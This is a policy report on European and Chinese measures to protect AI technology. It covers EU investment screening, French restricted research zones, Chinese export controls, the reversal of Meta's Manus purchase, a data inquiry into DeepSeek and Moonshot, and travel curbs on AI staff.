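Face recognition software could meet all three criteria, because it can shorten airport queues, help a drone identify a target and help a government track its critics. The Commission's AI category included high-performance computing, cloud services and data analytics as well as AI models, so assessors might have to consider both a cloud company's data centres and a developer's model weights. The Commission let them limit their assessment to the most relevant technologies.

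The assessors were to identify weaknesses and judge how likely each was to harm the EU's economic security, and how badly. They would consider who might exploit a weakness, trace the supply chain, look for points where one supplier could hold up everyone else, and compare Europe's position with other regions'. The assessment could not focus on a particular country. That probably made it easier for 27 governments with different views of China and the United States to take part, but it may also have made the findings less useful.

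The Commission wanted the assessment finished by the end of 2023, less than three months later. In January 2025 it still wrote about the results of the technology assessments in the future tense. By December 2025 it listed AI among the technologies it had assessed.

Companies were reluctant to help, and according to *De-risky business* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, they struggled to give the information requested without compromising trade secrets. An AI developer would have good reason to hesitate, since an honest account of its weak points would be useful to a spy. For the next round of assessments, the Commission appears to have replaced broad questionnaires with questions to selected companies and experts. That may produce better answers, but Kommerskollegium warns that the companies most willing to help may be less competitive ones that want protection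 from foreign rivals.

The Commission does not appear to have published the findings of its AI assessment. Under its recommendation, officials were to classify the final document "appropriately" and keep companies' answers confidential on request. There are good reasons not to publish a list of Europe's weak points, but a developer can't fix a weakness that only officials know about. Officials may have told some developers privately what they found.

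The European Commission's communication *Strengthening EU economic security*, which updated the strategy on 3 December 2025, describes in general terms how foreigners acquire European technology. It mentions acquisitions, research cooperation, reverse engineering and industrial espionage. Its six worked examples of risks and responses cover subjects including quantum technology, drones and solar equipment, but none is about AI.

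### European investment in foreign AI

In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments in AI, semiconductors and quantum technologies outside the EU. It worried that European money and expertise could help another country develop technology for its armed forces or intelligence services. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63 on reviewing outbound investments* (2025) covers generative AI systems trained with more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) basic calculations, as well as smaller ones trained largely on biological data or designed for biotechnology, space or defence.

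If a French developer opened a subsidiary in Singapore to train a model above that limit, France would be expected to record who owned the companies, how much they were investing, what intellectual property they were sharing and which key staff were moving. Manus left China by a similar route. The recommendation gives France no new power to stop the move, but France could use existing powers such as export controls.

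The Commission asked for this information because member states did not systematically collect it, so it could not have known how much AI expertise was leaving Europe through investment. Member states were to review deals going back to January 2021 and report by 30 June 2026. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes progress towards an EU system for screening such investments as gradual, because investment policy is still mainly a national matter. In September, Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, still listed only the recommendation.

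It is also unclear how much the AI assessment contributed to the recommendation. The Commission based its choice of technologies on its earlier list, work with national experts, a public consultation and concern about paperwork. It said the assessments would inform its approach to outbound investment, so it may have made the recommendation before it had their results.

### Foreign takeovers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* (June 2026) legally requires every member state to examine certain foreign investments for risks to security or public order. At the end of 2024, 24 of the 27 member states had a working screening system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released fifth annual report*.

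The lack of investment screening in some member states mattered because a company in one EU country can easily invest in another EU country. A foreign buyer could set up a subsidiary in a country without screening, then use it to buy a developer elsewhere in the EU. Some member states already examined such indirect purchases, and the regulation now requires all of them to do so.

A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* explains that mandatory screening covers companies that research or develop general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act or are suitable for space or defence applications. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" for models with especially powerful capabilities. A start-up that makes a chatbot for dentists would normally not be subject to mandatory screening, though member states may screen more widely.

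A buyer of a covered developer will need approval before completing the purchase. The national authority has up to 45 days for an initial review and can then investigate further. Other member states can comment and the Commission can give an opinion, but the developer's home country decides. A foreign fund that buys shares purely as an investment, with no intention of influencing the company, does not need approval under the regulation.

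Governments seldom block a deal. They handled 3,136 cases in 2024. Of the investments they formally screened, they approved 86 per cent without conditions and 9 per cent with conditions, and prohibited 1 per cent. Screening may still deter some buyers from making an offer, and it lets the state see who is trying to buy its technology companies.

Member states have 18 months to meet the regulation's minimum requirements, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026). The regulation cites the strategies of 2023 and 2025 and gaps in the previous rules as reasons for the change. The EU would probably have wanted the change even without an assessment of AI.

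### The plans of December 2025

Several plans in the December 2025 communication could help AI start-ups. The Commission would explore a pilot scheme to find start-ups in critical technologies that are vulnerable to hostile foreign buyers and direct those start-ups to European investors. It would also explore financial support for companies that might fail if the authorities turned away a foreign investor. This support could offset some of the harm that takeover controls do to start-ups' fundraising.

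The Commission also proposed a hub for information on economic risks, secure channels for exchanging classified material with member states, and a senior economic security adviser in each national government. A government that learned of a suspicious investor could then warn the others quickly.

The German Marshall Fund's *Too Little to Meet the Moment* argues that in the update the Commission admitted Europe's vulnerabilities without taking decisive measures. *Unveiling the European Union's Major Economic Security Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the new approach more sober and assertive than earlier versions. Both descriptions are fair, because the Commission wrote more forcefully about foreign threats than before but promised only to "explore" the two ideas that would help start-ups most.

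After the United States restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said this showed the need for "technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The next month, Euronews' *Commission to tighten EU market access as interference concerns rise* (2026) reported on draft rules that would allow risky foreign companies to be excluded from public contracts. The rules could bring European developers more customers, but would not make their secrets safer.

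Money is another obstacle. In September the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, warned that the Commission's plan to expand cloud computing and AI relied on funding nobody had secured and could leave Europe more dependent on foreign companies (EESC, 2026). The warning made the CSIS description of an assertive EU look less convincing. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) says that commitments to buy American chips and invest in the United States, made to avoid tariffs and export controls, also shape European AI policy.

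### Why the EU rarely protects a developer itself

The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so guarding laboratories and investigating spies are national tasks. The EU does have powers over trade and the common market, which allowed it to pass a regulation on takeovers.

| Task | What the EU does | What a member state does |
|---|---|---|
| Catching spies | Analyses intelligence for EU officials | Runs security services and investigates |
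| Foreign takeovers | Sets minimum rules and gives opinions | Approves or blocks the purchase |
| Investment abroad | Recommends a review | Decides how to collect the information |
| Access to laboratories | Advises universities on partners | Can require official approval, as France does |

This division leaves the Commission short of information. Its trade studies can show which products Europe buys from too few suppliers, but they are poor at predicting what a foreign government will do. Kommerskollegium gives the example of Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker whose acquisition raised security concerns only after the deal was complete. The Commission and member states were unprepared, and the supply of chips suffered. The agency suggests that national security services share more intelligence, but each government would have to agree.

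### France's restricted research zones

France controls who can enter sensitive laboratories, under a system for protecting the country's scientific and technical potential (PPST, its French initials). The general secretariat for defence and national security, which works under the prime minister, runs the system. *Protection numérique du potentiel scientifique et technique de la Nation*, a guide from the French cyber security agency, ANSSI, says that universities, laboratories and companies can all have restricted zones.

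The responsible ministry creates a zone at the request of the head of the institution, according to *Les données de la recherche produites en zone à régime restrictif*. A zone can protect both rooms and information on computers, as the engineering school Centrale Lille explains. An AI developer's zone might include the office where researchers discuss new training methods and the servers that hold the model weights.

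A new researcher then needs permission to enter. Under the French government's *Décret 2011-1425* (2011), the head of the institution can grant it only after the ministry gives a favourable opinion. No reasons are given for a refusal. People with clearance for national defence secrets are automatically treated as having a favourable opinion, as are some outside contractors. The French government's *Décret no 2024-430 du 14 mai 2024* (2024) simplified and clarified the access procedure from January 2025, and a new instruction from the French government (2025) followed in April 2025.

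Unlike British and Japanese vetting, the French check can protect knowledge that belongs to the laboratory itself. *La zone à régime restrictif (ZRR)*, from IHEMI, a training institute of the French interior ministry, lists harm to the country's economic interests among the possible grounds for protection, along with help to foreign armies and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A commercial AI laboratory could therefore qualify without doing any military work.

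It is hard to establish whether any AI company has a restricted zone. None, including Mistral, appears to have said publicly that it has one, and a company that did might prefer not to advertise it. There is more evidence about public computing laboratories. Jézéquel, the head of one of them, IRISA, objected when the state proposed restricted zones for these laboratories. In *De la PPST des laboratoires publics de recherche en informatique* (2018), he accepted that the threat was real and thought the zones probably worked well for nuclear and military research, but considered them completely unsuitable for public computing laboratories.

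Parliament's science and technology office held hearings on the zones two months later, with a closed session on foreign threats and a public one on procedures, according to the Sénat's *Les zones à régime restrictif (ZRR)*.

AI researchers often work with visitors, students and colleagues abroad, and a laboratory that must wait for a ministry's opinion on each newcomer could lose a good candidate. Restricted zones need not prevent publication. French law normally requires open access to data from publicly funded research, and work done in a restricted zone is not automatically exempt. A laboratory could release a harmless dataset while keeping a sensitive one private.

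A restricted zone would make it harder for a spy to join a French developer or copy files from its servers, but it would not stop approved researchers from leaving or prevent distillation.

### Research security

The EU also wants to help universities avoid partners that might misuse their work. The Council, where national governments meet, has issued a recommendation on research security, and the EU restricts who can take part in some of its research programmes. In December 2025 the Commission planned a Centre of Expertise on Research Security and an online platform to help universities check foreign partners.

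Suppose a Chinese institute offers money to an AI laboratory at a Dutch university. The platform might help the laboratory discover that the institute has links to an intelligence service, as MI5 said of the China General Technology Research Institute. The university would still decide whether to accept the money. If the project used EU funding, the Commission would have more power, because EU financial rules allow it to exclude high-risk organisations for security reasons.

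These measures mainly concern universities and public research institutes. A private developer that pays for its own research would gain little from them unless it joined an EU project or worked with a university. Methods developed jointly with a university can leak from the university as well as from the developer.

The European Commission also promised to pay attention to possible risks from foreign workers in strategic sectors and foreign students in science and engineering, but did not say what this would involve. AI laboratories recruit worldwide, so general suspicion of foreigners could deprive Europe of more expertise than it protected.

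### What the assessment achieved

A shared assessment makes sense in a common market. If France protects its AI companies but a neighbour does not examine foreign buyers, a hostile investor can enter the market through the neighbour. Kommerskollegium thinks the assessments helped governments reach a common understanding of the risks and discuss responses earlier. Smaller countries probably benefited most, since few of them could study AI, chips, quantum technology and biotechnology on their own.

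The takeover regulation supports the case for common rules, but it is weak evidence of the AI assessment's influence because it came from a wider effort to close gaps in investment screening. The recommendation on outbound investment is more closely connected to the assessment, but nearly two years later the EU has announced no controls as a result. AI developers who want help against spies still have to ask their own governments, as they did in October 2023.

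Some of the delay was unavoidable, because binding EU laws need the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments before they can apply in all 27 countries. But the Commission didn't need a new law to tell developers privately what the assessment had found, or to publish a summary that gave away no secrets. It also began with categories so broad that assessing them was bound to take a long time. Its next assessments will cover narrower groups of technologies, and it intends to look for remedies earlier. In September 2026, six of the ten technologies on the 2023 list still had no completed assessment.

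## Chinese laws that keep AI technology and data in the country

Chinese officials have powers over AI developers that the European Commission lacks. A Beijing company that wants to license a model abroad, move engineers to Singapore or sell itself to an American buyer may have to deal with four government bodies. The Ministry of Commerce controls technology exports, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, controls data transfers abroad. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that stopped the Manus sale, reviews foreign investment in China and Chinese investment abroad. The Ministry of State Security investigates spying. Most of the laws restrict what developers may do, though some punish people who steal developers' secrets.

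### The catalogue of controlled technologies

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export lists technologies that nobody may export and others that need a licence. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology are responsible for it and revised it for the fourth time in July 2025, according to JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency. Technologies not in the catalogue can be exported without a licence, but the exporter must register the contract.

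The 2020 revision added software that recommends content to individual users. The United States was then pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. The new entry meant ByteDance would need Beijing's permission to include the recommendation software in any sale.

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

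The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26. One ban covers the use of AI to write malicious code and keep changing its form. Others cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents built for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

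The draft would extend the licence requirement to models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, and to some designs for AI processors and memory chips, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above the size threshold. AI for finding software flaws would also become a restricted technology.

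Like a limit on computing power, the size limit will become less effective as training methods improve, and a developer could avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. Testing for world-leading capabilities avoids these problems, but a model that leads in October may no longer lead in January. The ministries promise to remove outdated technologies from the list, so they will have to update it often.

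The Chinese government says the change is routine and not aimed at any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links it to competition with Washington. Both explanations are plausible, since a government might want to keep automated hacking tools from criminals and its best models from a rival country.

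Officials had discussed stricter measures. The Ministry of Commerce consulted large AI and chip companies over the summer, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

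### How a developer gets permission

The Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, as amended in 2020, explain how to get a licence. They cover transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, including selling a patent, licensing software, sharing an unpublished technique and providing technical services. A company can therefore be exporting a method even when it shares it with its own foreign subsidiary.

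Suppose a Beijing developer wants to license a restricted model to a company in Malaysia. It applies to commerce officials, who have 30 working days to consider the request with science and technology officials. If they agree, they issue a letter of intent. The developer may begin serious negotiations and sign a contract only after receiving this letter. It then submits the signed contract, and officials have up to 15 more working days to decide on the export licence.

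The full process can therefore take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. The state also learns about the deal before the developer knows whether the customer will agree to a price.

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a temporary rule requires anyone exporting one of the 40 proposed technologies to register before the transfer. The rule has applied since 16 October and also covers transfers that had already begun. Exporters must identify themselves and the recipient, and report the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. They must also register if the owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes foreign. Companies have to judge for themselves whether the rule covers their technology.

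### Military uses, data and secrets

The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military goods and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. These items include technology and technical data as well as equipment. The law also covers supplying a controlled item to a foreign person or organisation, so a laboratory in Shanghai could need a licence to share controlled know-how with a foreign researcher working there.

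The law has its own licensing list, which the authorities updated for 2026 in the Ministry of Commerce's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025). China also restricts exports according to who the customer is. In January 2026 the ministry banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, or for any use that would strengthen Japan's armed forces, as the Chinese law firm Han Kun explains in *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (2026). An apparently harmless export to a Japanese hospital could therefore be illegal if the real customer were a defence contractor.

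A separate law, the Data Security Law of 2021, gives special protection to "important data", which could harm national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. A company must pass a CAC security assessment before sending any important data abroad. Under rules the CAC eased in March 2024, a company may treat its data as ordinary unless regulators have told the company, or announced publicly, that the data is important.

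The requirements for personal data depend mainly on how many people it concerns. A company needs the full assessment if it has sent abroad ordinary personal data on more than a million people, or sensitive data on more than 10,000, since the start of the year. For ordinary data on between 100,000 and a million people, it can use a standard contract or obtain a certificate instead. Smaller transfers of ordinary data generally need none of these. Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules.

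Model weights are harder to classify because a model can memorise parts of its training data. The proposed ban on exporting models trained on key sensitive data would settle the most serious cases without requiring evidence of what a particular model has memorised.

The state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. A company that builds an AI agent for the army may handle state secrets, and some of what it develops under the contract may become secret too. A developer's own training method does not become a state secret just because it is valuable.

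The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests" as well as state secrets. This wording is vague, so a researcher discussing an unpublished result with a foreign consultant may find it hard to know whether the law applies. The law also gives the Ministry of State Security wide powers to inspect and question.

Chinese criminal law also protects companies' trade secrets. Since March 2021, stealing a trade secret for a foreign organisation or person, or illegally supplying one to them, has been a separate crime punishable by up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. Prosecutors do not have to show a link to a foreign government.

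| Law | Main authority | What a developer might do wrong | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology export regulations | Ministry of Commerce | Transfer a listed method without permission | Loss of the gains and a fine of one to five times their value, or prosecution |
| Export Control Law | Ministry of Commerce for dual-use items | Supply a dual-use item without a licence | Usually a fine of five to ten times the value of the trade |
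| Data Security Law | CAC and regulators for each industry | Send important data abroad without an assessment | Up to 10 million yuan and suspension of business |
| Personal Information Protection Law | CAC | Send personal data abroad unlawfully | Up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover |
| Secrets and espionage laws | Ministry of State Security and the secrecy administration | Give state secrets to foreigners | Up to life in prison, or death in the gravest cases |

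### Moving a team to Singapore

If a Beijing start-up sent 15 engineers to a new Singapore office, the move could involve most of these laws, even if none of the engineers were spies and the company sold nothing.

If the engineers copy the code and weights to servers in Singapore, the company is exporting technology. It needs a licence to export restricted technology and may not export prohibited technology. The same rules apply if it transfers its patents to the Singapore company. If the engineers train new colleagues there, they may be providing a technical service, which can also count as an export.

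Customer records need separate checks because the CAC's rules cover them. If the company once worked for the police, someone must also check that the shared files contain no secret material. The founders' investment in the Singapore company requires another set of filings, and some staff may need permission to travel.

Approval from one authority does not guarantee approval from the others. The Ministry of Commerce could allow a software transfer while the CAC refused to let the user records leave the country. A company that moved all its files lawfully could still face NDRC review if a foreign buyer later tried to acquire it.

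A large company can employ specialists to handle these laws. A start-up, particularly one with a foreign investor waiting, may be tempted to move quickly and hope that none of its technology is on a list, but doing so became riskier in 2026.

### The outbound investment rules

China's first national regulation on outbound investment came into force on 1 July 2026. The State Council, China's cabinet, had published the 34-article regulation a month earlier, according to Ma's *China’s new regulation on outbound investment takes effect* (2026). The regulation provides for security reviews, controls on data and supervision throughout the life of an investment, according to China Briefing's *China’s New ODI Regulation* (2026).

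As well as money, the rules cover sending technical staff abroad and providing technical guidance and training there, so they apply to methods that engineers know but may not have written down. *Beijing asserts control over China's offshore tech transfers with landmark law* (Jennings, 2026) discusses this approach as a way to control the transfer of technology offshore.

The government also presents the regulation as help for Chinese companies. If they face barriers to investment in another country, officials can investigate and respond, which Jennings describes as authority to retaliate. An AI developer shut out of a foreign market might welcome that support, though the same government could also stop it from moving there.

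The NDRC followed with more detailed measures, in force since 1 December 2026. They replaced the 2017 rules and cover individual residents and other organisations as well as companies, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026). The old rules did not apply to individuals who invested abroad directly. Many Chinese founders own their foreign holding companies personally, so this change affects them more than it affects large companies that were already filing reports.

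China Briefing's *New China ODI Measures in Effect 1 December* (2026) explains that the new measures also widen the requirements for reporting, filing and approval. Investors must report major adverse events and large reinvestments by their foreign businesses, so officials can monitor a company after it has left China.

### Pressure to refuse American money

Chinese officials have reportedly pressed AI start-ups to turn down American investors. The reports describe pressure rather than a published ban, so it is hard to tell how many companies it affects or what happens to those that ignore it.

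The Chinese government is probably concerned that foreign shareholders can change what a company does with its technology. An American fund may encourage a founder to move the company closer to its customers. The fund will also eventually want to sell its shares, perhaps to an American technology group. Manus moved abroad and found an American buyer within months of Benchmark's investment.

American rules also gave Manus a reason to reincorporate in Singapore. China Money Network reported that the move let Manus's parent company avoid restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI firms. Both governments could therefore resist American investment in a start-up in China.

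Refusing foreign capital makes a start-up more dependent on Chinese funds and technology groups. DeepSeek and Moonshot have shown that a successful developer can raise large sums at home. A less famous company would have fewer choices. When the pressure to refuse is informal, the company also has no decision to challenge and no clear rule to show a foreign investor.

### How Beijing undid the Manus sale

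Butterfly Effect, a company that began in 2022, launched its AI agent Manus in March 2025. The company grew quickly, and Benchmark's investment that spring valued it at about $500 million. At launch, Manus relied on other companies' models, so Butterfly Effect's main assets were its software, its users and a team that knew how to make agents work.

Manus had left China and was formally a Singaporean company by the time Meta bought it on 29 December 2025. Chinese officials nevertheless opened an inquiry soon afterwards, and in January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the purchase complied with the rules on export control, technology exports and outbound investment. Meta said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

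In the end, Beijing relied on its review of foreign investment, which the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce run under measures in force since January 2021. Foreign investors need clearance to take control of Chinese businesses in sensitive fields, including important information technology. The measures cover both direct and indirect investment. If an investor has completed a prohibited purchase, officials can order it to sell and to restore the situation before the purchase.

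The decision came on 27 April 2026. Dechert, which does not name the companies, calls it the first prohibition China has publicly disclosed under this review. Officials considered where the technology came from, how the intellectual property had moved offshore and how the business had developed before the move. The company's registration in Singapore did not outweigh its Chinese origins.

Meta had owned Manus for about four months by then, and Manus had launched personal agents in messaging apps in February. By 12 June, Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*).

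On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again. Affected users had until 23 August to save work created since the purchase. The founders, Xiao Hong, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao, were back in control by the start of September, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). They were still discussing who would own the company, and Tencent might become its largest shareholder. If Tencent bought that stake, a Chinese technology group would be the main owner of a company that had moved abroad to raise money and find a buyer.

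A reasonable argument for the order is that controls on exports and foreign purchases mean little if a company can develop technology in China, register in Singapore and sell itself within months. Other governments also look beyond where a company is registered. But the parties learned of the prohibition only after completing the deal, when unwinding it was expensive.

The October draft would give officials earlier warning of a similar sale. Its list of technologies includes AI agents, and a change to a foreign owner or controller already triggers registration for listed technologies. A company like Manus that still had its technology in China would have to notify the state before the buyer took over. It is less clear how the rule would apply to technology that had already left China.

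Founders who want American customers or investors now have to decide much earlier where to build. They can stay in China and raise money there, or start abroad with a foreign team before there is any Chinese technology to transfer. Moving partway through has become the most dangerous choice. Most of the evidence for this effect is commentary from investors and journalists, since nobody can count the deals that founders decided not to attempt. China also loses out if its most ambitious researchers start abroad.

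### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China began investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent their users' questions to an American AI model. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the investigation, which followed a report Anthropic published on 10 September.

Anthropic alleged that seven Chinese developers had distilled its Claude models by passing their customers' requests to Claude. For example, a question typed into Moonshot's chatbot might be answered by Claude. Anthropic said Moonshot did this without telling its users.

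| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | About 23 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | Just over 400,000 |

In one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot, spread across 5,380 fraudulent accounts (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). That is fewer than six requests per account per day, about what an ordinary customer might send.

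While Washington complained that Chinese companies had taken something from American models, the CAC was worried about the information those companies might have sent in the process. Some of the questions concerned military facilities, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a Russian state media summary of Western reports, says that officials feared exposing sensitive military, police and company data to the Americans. CAC staff visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees.

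The regulator summoned all seven developers but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, because Anthropic had given detailed examples of requests from those two companies' users. Alibaba's campaign accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, so officials apparently cared more about the content of the requests than their number.

Under Chinese data law, a company that forwards a million cooking questions may have sent little that matters to the state, unless the questions identify the people who asked them. But one engineer's description of a military base could be "important data" or even a state secret, and the limits based on numbers of people would not excuse sending it abroad.

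As of 22 September the CAC had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. The CAC can act without a court's permission, including by ordering a product off the market. Anthropic's allegations also leave the companies in an awkward position, because proving that they sent no sensitive questions abroad may require them to show Chinese officials in detail how they used an American model.

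### Why open weights can still leave

Chinese developers publish some of the world's most capable open models while their government tightens its export controls. The October draft is much too lenient to end large open models from China, a possibility that Saillofest (2026) raised in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA*. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) shows this leniency in its account of the commerce ministry's explanation.

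The controls would not cover technology that is already public, whether released as open source or described in a paper. Kimi K3's published weights would therefore be exempt, despite the model's size. A company would need a licence for a new open release of restricted AI technology, but the ministry would grant it automatically, usually as soon as the company reported the release.

| How foreigners would get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
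|---|---|
| A website, app or programming interface | No export licence |
| A small version that runs on the user's own device | No export licence |
| Weights the developer has already published | No export licence |
| A new open release | Automatic licence |
| The developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A foreign customer's own servers | Ordinary licence |

The last row means that a developer could publish a model for everyone with an automatic licence, but might wait weeks for permission to install an unpublished version for one foreign bank. The bank might wait for the open release instead. The ordinary licence therefore matters most for models that a developer wants to keep closed and sell.

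The automatic licences are meant for exports that the state allows, not for prohibited technology. If a model's core technology were on the prohibited list because of the sensitive data used to train it, the developer presumably could not publish the model.

*China won't stop its AI from going global* reports an early use of the temporary system. On 22 October, an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The rule was only six days old, so registering did not delay them long. But the form is poorly suited to open releases, because developers must name the recipient and an open model can go to anyone.

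Beijing has good reasons to let these models leave the country. Foreign developers who build on a Chinese model get used to its tools and may later pay for its maker's online service. The Ministry of Commerce says it wants to support open-source AI and promises to make exports easier for cooperation within the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body through which China works with other governments on AI.

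Releasing a model's weights also gives away less than selling the company that made it. Moonshot can publish K3's weights and still keep what it needs to build the next model, but a foreign buyer of the company would get all of that. The state can therefore consistently permit the release and block the sale.

Nobody can recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so the state's best opportunity to stop a release comes just before publication. Automatic licensing gives the ministry notice at that point, even if the release normally goes ahead. If Chinese models moved clearly ahead of American ones, officials might replace the automatic licence with a full review. Developers that had built their foreign business on open models would then have to wait for permission, or offer the new model only through their own services.

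## China's travel restrictions on AI staff

A leading AI engineer in China may need government permission to attend a conference abroad, even if they work for a private company and have broken no law. Beijing does not appear to have published a rule requiring this, but a regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets ministries stop citizens who break rules on exports or technology transfers from leaving the country.

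Nearly everything outsiders know about the unpublished restrictions comes from four news reports. The Wall Street Journal and The Information each published one in early 2025, and Bloomberg published two in 2026. Many other outlets repeated these reports, so a claim that appears in several outlets usually comes from a single source.

| Date | Event | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | The Wall Street Journal reports that officials are telling leading AI staff to avoid the United States | Anonymous sources |
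| March 2025 | The Information reports that DeepSeek's parent company is holding staff passports | Three anonymous sources |
| 26 May 2026 | Bloomberg reports that some staff at private firms need approval to travel | Anonymous sources |
| 31 July 2026 | The State Council publishes new exit and entry rules | Official text |
| 15 September 2026 | The rules take effect | Official text |
| 28 September 2026 | Bloomberg reports that some families need approval too | Anonymous sources |

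The anonymity is unsurprising, since a Chinese engineer who described the restrictions openly could get into trouble. The four reports are consistent with one another, but outsiders can't check the details, including how many people the restrictions cover.

### Travel advice and held passports in 2025

In February 2025 Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Taipei Times. GZERO Media (2025) described these as warnings, not a formal ban, from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. Earlier that month Xi Jinping, China's leader, had met AI executives and urged them to keep a "sense of national duty". Researchers could presumably have ignored the advice without breaking a law, but few would want to annoy officials whose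 help their company needed.

DeepSeek's measures were stricter. According to NDTV's summary of The Information's report, High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, to stop them from going abroad without approval. The aim was to prevent leaks of information that "could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets", according to The Information's report as quoted in The Verge's news item *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*.

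The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the restrictions came from DeepSeek's managers or the government, or how many employees they affected. DeepSeek then had about 130 employees and High-Flyer about 200, so even a rule covering all staff at both companies would have affected only a few hundred people.

Reports also disagree about when the DeepSeek controls began. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, from May 2026, dates them to "earlier this year". This is almost certainly a mistake, because the Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* covered the story in March 2025. The Next Web also writes that staff gave up their passports shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, which came out in January 2025.

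The government's own approval system may be newer. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, summarising Bloomberg, dates the restrictions on private firms to the start of 2026. DeepSeek's researchers therefore probably handed in their passports in 2025 and came under a wider official system the following year, although the company may already have been following official orders when it collected them.

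### Approval for staff, then for families

By May 2026, Chinese government agencies had begun requiring people in advanced AI work whom they considered strategically important to get approval from the "relevant authorities" before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Bloomberg said their employers included Alibaba and DeepSeek.

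The restrictions covered founders and executives as well as researchers. Nusca (2026) noted in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that it was unclear whether officials chose people by seniority or by role. The Next Web wrote of several thousand researchers across the industry but gave no source, so the figure is best treated as a guess.

In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. According to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, officials had told some of the people affected about the requirement and planned to add more people over time. The requirement was not a total ban on travel, and Bloomberg could not establish whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction.

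The extension of the restrictions to families suggests that officials want to discourage engineers from emigrating as well as prevent leaks. An engineer's young children know nothing about training methods, but an engineer whose family is already abroad has much less reason to return, so restricting the family's travel makes emigration harder. No source in the reports gives this explanation, though it accounts for the restrictions on families better than secrecy does.

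### What happens when an engineer wants to travel

Nobody has published the list of AI staff whose travel is restricted, or the criteria for it, but an agency or employer may tell people that they are on it. A senior researcher working on the next model at a private developer in Hangzhou would be an obvious candidate for the list, but a junior colleague who knows the same methods may be free to speak at a conference in Vancouver.

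The Next Web reports that Chinese companies ask top AI researchers to surrender their passports because their work could give them access to state or commercial secrets. Some companies present this as their own policy and others as government guidance. The distinction matters because a researcher could argue with her manager about a company policy but would probably not try to argue with a ministry.

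She then applies for permission. None of the reports names the agency that decides, or describes a form, a deadline or a list of acceptable reasons for travel. A conference has a fixed date, so a slow answer could have the same effect as a refusal.

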